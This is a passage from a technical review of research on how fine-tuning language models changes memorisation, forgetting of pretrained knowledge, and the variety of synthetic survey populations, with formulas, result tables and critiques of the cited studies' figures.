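One epoch added almost no memorisation for any task. Further epochs increased it substantially for summarisation and dialogue but hardly at all for the other two tasks. Most of the flagged text was not verbatim. After fine-tuning, exact copies made up 4.23 of the 22.33 percentage points for summarisation and only 0.02 of the 8.27 for dialogue, so a test for exact copies would have missed nearly all the leakage from the medical conversations used for dialogue.

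The differences in memorisation between tasks could have come from their different datasets, so Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on one set of clothing reviews, either to summarise each review or to classify its sentiment. The model memorised more when fine-tuned to summarise. They argue that a summary requires information from most of the input, while a few words are often enough to judge sentiment. In the fine-tuned models, attention (the weight given to each input token while writing the output) was spread widely for summarisation and dialogue, and concentrated on a few tokens for classification and question answering.

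Slack and Al Moubayed later found memorisation rates for question answering that were far from zero, at 9.7% for Pythia 2.8B and 20.8% for Llama 3 70B. Question answering still had the lowest rate of the three task types in their main comparison, and instruction following had the highest, at 14.3% and 29.7% for the same models. Model size probably accounts for part of the difference from Zeng and colleagues' results. The loss function is another likely reason, since Zeng and colleagues trained T5 to produce only the answer, while the loss that Slack and Al Moubayed give covers every token of the sample, including the article that a question is about.

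The planted-code experiments suggest that memorisation depends on whether the model can copy the answer from the prompt, a more specific explanation than the type of task. Schwarzschild and colleagues always included the code in the answer that the model had to learn, but varied whether the prompt also contained it. When it did, models learned to copy the code and could fail to recall it once it was removed from the prompt, even after extensive repetition. When the prompt hid the code and the model had to predict it from the rest of the email, later recall could become reliable. This may be because a model that can copy the code already gives it a probability close to 1, so p − f is close to zero and the gradient does little to store the code in the weights.

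This complicates Zeng and colleagues' account, in which tasks that use more of the input cause more memorisation. A model need not store a detail it uses if the detail is always there to copy. However, Zeng and colleagues looked for recall of input text, while Schwarzschild and colleagues looked for recall of a code in the answer. If being able to copy details does reduce memorisation, the survey generator is at greater risk of memorising its data, because no prompt supplies the respondents' answers and the model has to predict every one.

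### Stopping early and changing the loss

Partial copying gives some warning of exact copying. Slack and Al Moubayed scored partial copying by the overlap of 4-, 5- and 6-grams. They found that in the epoch before a sample became extractable, its score was usually well above the average for samples the model never memorised. They therefore proposed ending fine-tuning once the average score on the training set exceeds 20. An average near 20 could mean the model copies about the first seven tokens of every 20-token passage, or that it copies a fifth of the passages in full and nothing from the rest. They chose this threshold because it worked well in their experiments, so other datasets may need a different one.

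Their second remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda \sum_{g}\Big[\max\{0,\; p_\theta(g) - p_{\theta_0}(g) - \tau\}\Big]^2$$

For each n-gram g, p_θ(g) is its probability under the model being trained and p_θ₀(g) is its probability under the pretrained model. Both are products of the n-gram's token probabilities. The margin τ sets how far p_θ(g) may exceed p_θ₀(g) without a penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With a margin of 0.1, an n-gram whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.6 adds about 0.25λ to the loss, while a common phrase that has risen from 0.55 to 0.6 adds nothing. The penalty therefore applies to phrases that fine-tuning has made unusually probable, but computing it requires running the pretrained model alongside the one being trained.

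Slack and Al Moubayed compared both remedies with the goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, introduced. It leaves some tokens out of the loss:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i} G_i \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The mask G_i is 0 for about one token in k and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens kept. The model still reads the dropped tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it is therefore more likely to get those tokens wrong, and one wrong token usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original text.

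Averaged over six models, the results were:

| Method | Samples memorised | Drop in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.4% | – |
| Stop at an n-gram score of 20 | 8.29% | 7.80 points |
| n-gram penalty | 5.45% | 4.95 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.05% | 5.18 points |

The drop of almost eight points is relative to the best score from ordinary fine-tuning, and combines different metrics for different tasks. Slack and Al Moubayed describe the performance loss from early stopping as minimal, but a drop of this size would be serious in many applications. Early stopping is the simplest remedy but the most damaging to performance, presumably because it ends training before the model has fully learned the task. The penalty did better than the goldfish loss on average, though not for Mistral 7B. It cut memorisation by about 70% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The reduction of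 "up to 40%" given in the abstract is relative to the stopping rule.

How the goldfish loss chooses which tokens to drop matters more as the number of epochs grows. If it drops a new random quarter of tokens in each epoch, the chance that a given token is dropped in all eight epochs is only one in 65,536, so the model trains on nearly every token at least once. Hans and colleagues avoid this by computing the mask from a hash of the 13 preceding tokens, which drops the same tokens in every epoch and in every copy of a passage. Slack and Al Moubayed describe their version as a random sampling of dropped tokens. If their sample changed between epochs, their comparison understates how much the goldfish loss can reduce memorisation.

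With a fixed mask, the goldfish loss limits memorisation even during very long training. Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures, with a Rouge-L overlap score above 0.95. With the goldfish loss, the score stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the goldfish loss reduced exact copying by models of 70 and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text outside the additional training.

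The goldfish loss protects short passages much less than long ones. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.999 to each trained token and 0.95 to each dropped token, with one token in three dropped. The chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77% with the ordinary loss to 1% with the goldfish loss. For 20 tokens, the length that Slack and Al Moubayed tested, the same calculation gives a fall from 98% to 70%. A survey record may be short and predictable enough to get this weaker protection.

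The goldfish loss also does not hide which texts a model was trained on. In a separate experiment, Hans and colleagues found that one membership attack still identified well over 60% of training texts while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of others. Training also requires more text, because only some tokens count towards the loss. At k = 4, the model needs 26.7 billion tokens of input for 20 billion to count. Repeated text remains a problem too. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), the goldfish loss reduced memorisation in a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, but combining it with LoRA reduced memorisation further, especially when the data contained duplicates.

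Before training, developers can also remove the examples a model is most likely to memorise. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these, using features such as the pretrained model's loss on each sequence and how far one trial update lowered it. Removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk cut Qwen2.5 1.5B's memorisation from 3.72% to 1.87% on code and from 4.87% to 2.90% on conversations, and nearly eliminated it on the other three datasets. Removing a random 10% changed the rate by 7% or less. The targeted removal raised perplexity on held-out text by at most 1.6%, a much smaller loss of performance than stopping early causes. However, they tested it only after a single epoch.

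## How much pretrained knowledge is lost, and is it erased?

Fine-tuning can leave a model's earlier abilities almost intact or lower its test scores by tens of percentage points, depending on the training settings and the test. A lower score does not prove the knowledge is gone, because brief retraining or edits to the weights have recovered much of what models seemed to have forgotten. However, recovery can become harder as fine-tuning continues.

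### How researchers measure forgetting

The simplest measure of forgetting is the change in loss on text similar to the pretraining data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tracks loss on a general pretraining corpus while models learn a specialised subject, and reports less forgetting in models whose pretraining already included some text on that subject. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) express the change in loss as an equivalent reduction in pretraining data, which is easier to interpret. A score of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts general text only as well as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens.

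Loss on real text can stay the same even when a model's predictions change a lot, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the base model gives three continuations probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the text contains the second. If fine-tuning changes the probabilities to 10%, 30% and 60%, the loss on that token stays at 1.20, although the model's preference has reversed. Researchers can detect this by comparing the two models' predictions directly, for example with the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model, which is 0.90 here. But divergence also rises when fine-tuning corrects a mistake, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the model has got worse.

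Benchmarks test whether such changes affect what the model can do. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, average scores over nine categories, including code, mathematics, general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests. However, an average can stay the same while a model loses some correct answers and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare answers question by question. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning, each with four options:

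| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong before | 100 | 200 |

A model can score 70% on the same 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning even if 100 of its answers change from right to wrong, as long as another 100 change from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues call the share of questions in the first group forgetting, F, and the share in the second group backward transfer. Both are 10% in this example.

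Some of these changes may be luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random, and that its guesses before and after fine-tuning are independent. They then subtract the forgetting that guessing alone would produce:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(0,\; F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})\right)$$

Here a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after. In the example, a random choice among four options is wrong three times as often as it is right, so 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky guesses. About 30 of those 100 would turn wrong by chance, which leaves a corrected value of 7%. Some noise remains after the correction because Harmon and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would answer some questions differently on a second run.

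*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) gives an example of average accuracy barely changing while many individual answers change. After 200 updates on instruction data, Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but its answers changed on 32.8% of them. These changes include switches from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another, so at most 17.5% of the questions can have turned from right to wrong, which would be about eight times the fall in accuracy.

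### Kalajdzievski's scaling laws

Kalajdzievski wanted to predict forgetting from the amount of fine-tuning. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The number of trained parameters is proportional to the LoRA rank, which Kalajdzievski varied from 8 to 256. The two datasets were OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a set of 100 news articles from September 2023, too recent for the model to have seen. Each run was a single epoch of 260 updates, with 32 examples per update.

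To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski ran the base model on Wikipedia text and recorded the token it predicted at each position. Forgetting, L_f, is the fine-tuned model's average loss on those predicted tokens. L_f is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the base model does not give its own predictions a probability of 1.

Forgetting rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss, L_ft, fell:

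$$L_f \approx s - c\,L_{ft}$$

The slope c was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so each drop of 0.1 in fine-tuning loss came with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 for OpenOrca and 0.11 for the news. Across all the LoRA ranks, the line explained 94.5% of the variation for OpenOrca and 97.4% for the news.

Forgetting also followed a shifted power law in the number of trained parameters, P, and the number of updates, N:

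$$L_f(P,N) \approx s' - c'\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

The other letters are fitted constants. The bracket shrinks as P or N grows, so forgetting rises towards a ceiling, s', by smaller and smaller amounts. With the exponents for OpenOrca, doubling the updates would close about 54% of the remaining gap to the ceiling if parameters were unlimited, and doubling the parameters would close about 17% if updates were unlimited. These limiting cases are far outside the data, but they suggest that forgetting depends more strongly on training length than on the number of trained parameters.

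The effects also showed in the models' behaviour. Kalajdzievski gave the models 50 harmful instructions, and the base model refused 32. The model with the fewest trained parameters refused 24 after training on the news and 16 after training on OpenOrca, although neither dataset was meant to weaken its refusals.

Kalajdzievski concluded that developers cannot avoid forgetting by stopping early or training fewer parameters. But the laws provide little evidence about training for many epochs, because the runs made only one pass over the data and ended before overfitting. The news runs may have repeated some text, since 100 articles had to supply 8,320 examples, which were probably short or overlapping.

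### Does the same fit always cost the same forgetting?

Stopping a run early reduces forgetting, even under Kalajdzievski's laws, but the model has also learned less by then, so it is only at an earlier point on the same line relating forgetting to fit. Early stopping would be useless at a given level of fit only if that line stayed the same whatever the training settings. Kalajdzievski's main runs varied only the LoRA rank and the number of updates, so they could not establish this. In an appendix, Kalajdzievski found that the linear law tended to underestimate forgetting for other fine-tuning methods and very different numbers of parameters.

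Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, varied the learning rate instead. They fine-tuned four models, each with one billion parameters, until they overfitted, and tested their general abilities on six benchmarks along the way. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on the benchmarks. This appears to be because reaching a given loss in larger steps changes the model's internal representations more. When Rofin and colleagues increased the size of an update, the representations moved proportionally further from those of the base model, but the improvement in loss grew less than proportionally.

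Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in test scores, which matters because training loss alone does not show how useful a model is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs to choose the right software tools for a request. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on its earlier abilities. How much a model forgets therefore does not depend only on how well it learns the new task.

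Some tasks still require a trade-off between learning the task and keeping earlier abilities. When Joshi and colleagues trained the same model on US bar exam questions, the settings with the best combined score raised accuracy by 23.3 points and lowered earlier abilities by 9.9. Limiting the loss of earlier abilities to 3 points reduced the accuracy gain to 7.3.

These results do not contradict the part of Kalajdzievski's conclusion that says stopping earlier, with all other settings fixed, cannot reduce forgetting without also reducing learning. Joshi and colleagues conclude that using fewer epochs would not have prevented the severe forgetting they saw, because it began early in training.

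Once held-out loss stops improving, further forgetting brings no benefit by that measure, and stopping at the lowest held-out loss avoids it. Developers who train past that point because people prefer the answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, need to check whether the improvement is worth the loss of other abilities.

### What comparisons of many models found

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 fine-tuned models with their starting versions on 12 public benchmarks, which gives a better estimate of forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning than experiments on one or two models. The comparison covered common training methods, including instruction tuning, further pretraining on code or mathematics, and training on worked reasoning. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Many models also correctly answered mathematics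 and logic questions that their starting versions had got wrong. Instruction-following models trained on small sets of reasoning examples lost and gained very little.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports much heavier losses. Across 19 fine-tuned models, scores for general abilities were on average 33.2 percentage points lower than those of the starting versions. Eight models specialised in mathematics, eight in coding and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals.

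Much of this difference probably comes from the tests. The average fall of 33.2 points covers 11 test results, and the two from the nutrition models fell by about 76 points each. After fine-tuning on English meal descriptions, these models answered in the user's language 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%, and recognised that a request was not about food 22.6% of the time, down from 98.8%. Without these two results, the average fall is 23.7 points, which is still large. Several of the remaining tests also check whether the model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

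Harmon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and gave base models worked examples to show them the answer format. Joshi and colleagues compared multiple-choice tests with tests that require a written answer, such as code and mathematics, on the same models. Most of the loss was in the written tests, while multiple-choice scores were more stable. Even some of the forgetting that Harmon and colleagues recorded may have come from formatting. They found coding models that wrapped their answers in Python code, where the scoring program could miss them even if the model knew the answer.

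### Erased or suppressed?

Knowledge is erased if the fine-tuned model no longer stores it, and suppressed if the model still stores it but does not use it when prompted. The distinction matters mainly for repair. If knowledge about a type of person is erased or suppressed, that type is missing from the survey agency's synthetic population, but the agency may be able to recover suppressed knowledge without collecting new data.

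In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) found early signs of suppression in BERT and GPT-2. They trained the models on 23 types of fact in turn, such as people's native languages and the manufacturers of products, and repeated the cycle many times. In the early cycles, facts that a model had already learned sometimes seemed to disappear, then returned quickly when the model trained on an unrelated type of fact.

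In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt. As Harmon and colleagues summarise this account, the abilities themselves remain. Tang and colleagues use a similar idea in their own theory, and write a model's output as a mixture over possible tasks t:

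$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_t p(t\mid x)\; p(y\mid x,t)$$

Suppose the base model treats the greeting "Hello, world!" as conversation with a probability of 99%. After fine-tuning on meals, it does so with a probability of only 20% and otherwise treats the greeting as a request for nutritional values, even though it can still converse as well as before. A prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data may shift the probability back towards conversation. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha and colleagues' work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

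If a model succeeds with a new prompt, the ability has survived, but failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is lost, because another prompt might have worked. Retraining allows a more systematic test, provided that it does not teach the missing facts again.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented biographies to test whether forgotten facts are erased. They pretrained a model on 100,000 people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model for one epoch on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% when the retraining followed the whole of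 the last stage. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

Their experiment on safety training is weaker evidence. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on ten examples made Llama 2 7B Chat more obedient and cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Ten epochs on ten refusals of harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%. The refusals may have restored the old behaviour, but they could also have taught the model a simple new habit of refusing.

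### Why forgotten facts can return

Palit and colleagues studied how a model can lose access to facts that it still stores. They pretrained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, so people in A and B came from different cities, for example. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of the facts in A collapsed, partly returned during the same training, and then declined slowly. The model was never trained on A again, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

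The collapse happens because early updates raise the logits of all the answers on B's list by a common amount. Suppose that for a person in A, the correct city has a logit of 5, another city on A's list has 3, and the best city on B's list has 2. If training adds 4 to every city on B's list, the best of them rises to 6 and the model chooses it. The correct city still ranks above the other city on A's list, so subtracting the common shift would restore the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared. Only the slow decline remained, which came from changes specific to individual facts.

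Training can reverse the shift because the network rescales its internal vectors to a fixed size, so a large component shared by every fact leaves less room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Early in training, the shared component helps the model choose from B's list. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the component makes them harder to tell apart, and further training shrinks it.

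This experiment was designed to produce a collapse, so Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, which was pretrained on ordinary text. They taught it new facts and tracked its recall of old ones it had previously answered correctly. Recall of the old facts collapsed again. It recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people, but not when they followed a pattern, such as products whose type hints at the manufacturer. The shared shift still helped the model predict the patterned answers, so training did not remove it.

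In both cases, the researchers restored most of the lost facts by removing the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but at the same accuracy on those facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one.

A few more epochs may therefore restore some facts from pretraining, but many more gradually make the model forget them. A developer who tests only one checkpoint cannot tell which is happening.

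### When suppression becomes erasure

Brief retraining works less well after long fine-tuning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with an artificial grammar. After training a network on the full grammar, the researchers fine-tuned it on sequences that never used some of the rules. They then took copies from different points in fine-tuning, retrained them on the full grammar and counted the updates needed to restore the missing rules to nearly their original frequency.

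Recovery took more updates the longer fine-tuning had lasted. After short fine-tuning, the network relearned the missing rules at several levels of the grammar much faster than an untrained network learned them. After long enough fine-tuning, it lost this advantage. Any traces of the rules left in its weights no longer helped it relearn them, so the rules were erased for practical purposes.

The missing rules resemble the survey's sampling zeros, because the pretrained network could produce them but the fine-tuning data contained no examples. The network's loss on these rules kept rising during fine-tuning, as the softmax calculation for a missing output suggests. The experiment does not show how many epochs would have the same effect on a large language model, whose pretraining covers far more than one grammar.

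Limited capacity is another cause of real erasure. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model with 6 million parameters could therefore hold only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. If pretraining has already filled that space, the model has to overwrite something to learn more.

To test this, Marek and colleagues pretrained one such model on 17,000 tokens per parameter and another on only 20, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. They added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on text it had generated itself, a form of replay. The model trained on less text had spare capacity and improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, while the other was nearly full and could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. If fine-tuning had merely suppressed the model's English, this trade-off would not have been necessary,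 so the result is good evidence of overwriting, although the models were thousands of times smaller than those in common use.

Suppression and erasure can occur in the same run, and a single accuracy score combines their effects. The sudden losses in the experiments by Zheng, Palit and their colleagues were mostly suppression. Erasure better explains the slower decline that followed and the losses in models without spare capacity.

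### What happens to memorised pretraining text?

Fine-tuning also affects a model's ability to recite text from its pretraining data. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested this in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* using StarCoder2, a family of code models. They fine-tuned three sizes of the model for three epochs on 20,000 Java files. After each epoch, they prompted the model with 100 tokens from each of 1,000 pretraining samples and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. All the samples had several copies in the pretraining data, so the recitation rates are higher than they would be for typical code.

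| Model size | Before fine-tuning | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 38.9% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | 39.5% | 1.5% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| 15 billion parameters | 45.5% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

Salerno and colleagues report that about 30% of the previously extractable samples could no longer be extracted from the largest model after three epochs. But their table shows a fall of 30 percentage points, from 45.5% to 15.5% of all samples tested, which is about two thirds of the samples the model could originally complete.

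Almost all of the fall in memorisation of the pretraining files came in the first epoch, while memorisation of the fine-tuning files kept rising in later epochs. Of the passages that appeared more than three times in the fine-tuning files, the smallest model could complete 26.3% before fine-tuning and 45.9%, 59.5% and 63.1% after successive epochs.

The 7-billion-parameter model gives some evidence that the first drop was partly suppression. Its extraction rate rose from 1.5% to 11.0% during the second epoch, so at least 9.5% of the samples became extractable again. The researchers had excluded samples that also appeared in the fine-tuning files, but similar code in those files may have helped the model relearn the remaining samples.

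Counting only exact matches also overstates the loss. In the largest model, exact matches fell by two thirds, but BLEU, which measures partial overlap with the original text, fell by only about a quarter, from 0.71 to 0.54. Many outputs that no longer matched the original word for word still resembled it.

Some kinds of text were much harder to extract after fine-tuning than others. For the smallest model, the extraction success rate fell from 68.5% to 6.5% for software licences, but from 75.6% to 18.9% for dictionaries and similar data structures. One likely reason for the larger drop for licences is that the fine-tuning files came from projects with a type of licence that StarCoder2's pretraining data had excluded. The model may have learned to write the new licence instead of the old one after the same kind of opening comment.

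Fine-tuning can also increase recall of pretraining data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that it can make models reproduce long passages of copyrighted books from that data.

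## Why do rare but plausible outputs disappear?

Rare but plausible outputs disappear because fine-tuning lowers the probability of whatever is missing from the training set, even if it could really occur. The probability never reaches zero, but it can fall so low that the output is unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples. Lim and colleagues' work on synthetic populations measures this loss most directly. It is less clear how much of the lost variety came from pretraining, because models that never trained on ordinary text also generate many combinations absent from their training data.

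### Counting sampling zeros and structural zeros

*Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) defines a sampling zero as a feature combination that is in the population but not in the sample, and a structural zero as one that is in neither.

Telling them apart requires a list of everyone in the population, which a transport agency does not have. In *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, Kim and Bansal (2022) merged South Korean travel surveys from 2010, 2016 and 2021, treated the resulting file of more than a million people as the whole population, and trained their models on a random 5% of it. Lim and colleagues, who include Kim and Bansal, used the same data and design. They report 1,006,391 records, but their training sample of 53,315 is 5% of 1,066,319, the number in Kim and Bansal's paper, so the lower figure is probably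 a misprint.

Each record has 13 attributes, such as age group, income, type of work and main means of travel. Their 70 categories allow about 197 million combinations, of which 264,005 occur in the merged file. The training sample contains 30,837 of these, or 11.7%, but they cover 56.4% of the people because they include most of the common combinations. The other 43.6% of people have a combination that is missing from the training sample, called a sampling zero.

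Two measures compare a generated population G, with M records, to the real population H, with N people:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} 1[g_j \in H] \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1[h_i \in G]$$

Precision is the share of generated records whose combination exists in the population, so every structural zero the model generates lowers it. Recall is the share of real people whose combination the model generated at least once, so combinations shared by more people count for more. Suppose 60 people in a village of 100 share one combination, 30 share another and the last ten are all different. A model that generates only the two common combinations has a recall of 90%, although it has missed ten of the twelve combinations.

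Kim and Bansal point out that recall also rises with the number of records generated, so both they and Lim and colleagues had each model generate about a million. How rare a combination must be to effectively disappear depends on this number. A combination with a probability of one in a million has a 63% chance of appearing in a million records. If fine-tuning cuts its probability to one in ten million, the chance falls to 10%. Small changes in the probabilities of individual attributes can cause such a drop, because the probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its attributes. For example, halving the probability of each of three unusual attributes makes the record eight times rarer.

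### What the fine-tuned model generated

Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a reduced version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters. They wrote each attribute as a sentence of the form "The respondent's age group is ..." and trained the model on all 13 sentences in a row. After training, they gave the model the beginning of the first sentence and let it complete the record.

They tried two ways of ordering the sentences. One was random order, a method Borisov, Seßler and colleagues (2022) introduced for tables in general in *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators*. The other order came from a Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes depend on which, learned from the training sample. For example, it put education status first, and age group before possession of a driving licence.

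The comparison included a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated records from real ones. It also included GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted without fine-tuning, and plain resampling, which draws records from the training sample. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) suggests resampling as a baseline for any table generator, because a model that cannot beat it has added nothing. These were the results:

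| Method | Recall | Precision | Distinct combinations | Error on pairs of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the training sample | 56.4% | 100% | 30,837 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o with examples in the prompt | 50.2% | 84.6% | 40,666 | 0.617 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, ordered attributes | 76.0% | 95.3% | 120,541 | 0.604 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, random order | 80.3% | 90.8% | 180,504 | 0.394 |
| GAN | 80.8% | 81.4% | 263,925 | 0.094 |

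Any recall above 56.4% must come from sampling zeros. The random-order model therefore covered at least 23.9 of the 43.6 percentage points that resampling misses, and the ordered model covered at least 19.6. Lim and colleagues suggest that random ordering gives more variety because the model learns to predict each attribute from many sets of other attributes.

GPT-4o's recall was even lower than that of resampling, so it failed to generate many combinations that were in the training sample. This happened even though Lim and colleagues told the model to act as an expert in South Korean demographics, had it check each person for consistency in four steps, and showed it 150 randomly chosen records in every call. They attribute the low recall to the model's tendency to produce the most typical people.

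This comparison shows that a model with broad pretrained knowledge can still almost never generate a plausible case such as a 78-year-old cyclist. It does not show what the small GPT-2 would have generated without fine-tuning, since GPT-4o is a far larger model that OpenAI had already trained as an assistant. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) found a related weakness in American health-survey records that two models generated from prompts. The variables they reproduced least well tended to have many categories, or categories that few people fall into.

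### Epochs and temperature

Lim and colleagues trained the ordered model for different numbers of epochs. With more epochs, precision rose and recall fell. They explain that the model relied more on the sample and less on the relationships between attributes that it had learned in pretraining.

With unlimited training, a model that can fit its data perfectly approaches the first row of the table, with 100% precision and 56.4% recall. The counting model of epochs has the same limit. Copying the sample also raises precision, so rising precision is not evidence that a model has learned which people are impossible.

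The reported model was still well short of that limit. It had probably trained for about 40 epochs, the number Lim and colleagues use to estimate time and cost. One likely reason it hadn't copied the sample is that the training program kept reordering the sentences, as far as the Bayesian network allowed. The model therefore trained on the same person many times but on the same text less often.

The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random without any further training. It divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax:

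$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Lower temperatures, which favour the most probable tokens, raised precision and reduced recall, much as extra epochs did. Higher temperatures had the opposite effect.

However, raising the temperature only partly substitutes for training for fewer epochs. Suppose a fine-tuned model assigns 99% probability to a value that appears in the sample, 0.9% to a plausible value that does not, and 0.1% to an impossible one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to 88.7%, 8.5% and 2.8%. This makes the plausible value about nine times as likely and the impossible one about 28 times as likely. Temperature never changes which of the two is more likely, so it cannot restore the difference between them if long training has erased it.

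Lim and colleagues chose their settings by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It was 85.2% for the random-order model, 84.6% for the ordered one and 81.1% for the GAN. They conclude from these scores that fine-tuned language models generate better populations than the alternatives.

### Real people counted as impossible

That conclusion depends on treating a million survey records as the whole population of a country of about 50 million. Precision counts a real person's combination of attributes as a structural zero if nobody in the merged file shares it. Lim and colleagues assume that such people are rare, but from the data there appear to be many.

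The 53,315 training records contain 30,837 combinations. The other 1,013,004 records add 233,168 more, an average of 23 new combinations per 100 records. New combinations become less frequent as records accumulate, so the rate must be below 23 per 100 by the end of the file. A power-law curve through the two known totals gives a rate of about 18 per 100 at that point.

If that is right, about 18% of the people in a second survey of the same size would have a combination that the first survey lacks. A perfect generator, drawing people from the true population, would therefore have a precision of only about 82%. Its recall would also be about 82%, because the two surveys would be interchangeable. It would generate about 264,000 distinct combinations. These scores are rough because the curve is based on only two points, although the average of 23 implies they should be at least 77%.

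The GAN's results are very close to this standard, although some of its unmatched records may be impossible and it misses some real but rare people. The ordered language model's precision of 95.3% is probably higher than a sample of real people would achieve, and the model generated fewer than half as many combinations as the real population contains. Both results suggest that it generates too many common types of people. Doing so may raise the F1 score, since a perfect generator would score about 82%, below both fine-tuned language models.

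The last column of the table supports this reading. It shows how much the generated and real populations differ in how often each pair of categories occurs together, where zero is a perfect match. The ordered model's error was more than six times the GAN's and almost as large as GPT-4o's. Lim and colleagues argue that language models favour people whose attributes fit together over exact proportions. But a traffic simulation needs the right number of people of each type, as well as types that could exist.

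An agency can correct some of these errors by reweighting the generated records to match census totals, but this cannot add a combination that the model never produced. Reweighting can also make other errors worse. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, a standard method brought some variables much closer to the real distribution but moved others further away.

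### Pretrained knowledge or ordinary smoothing?

A model can generate sampling zeros without any knowledge of the world by treating neighbouring age groups alike, which statisticians call smoothing. Showing that the variety comes from pretraining would require comparing the fine-tuned model with an identical one that started from random weights, a control that Lim and colleagues did not include.

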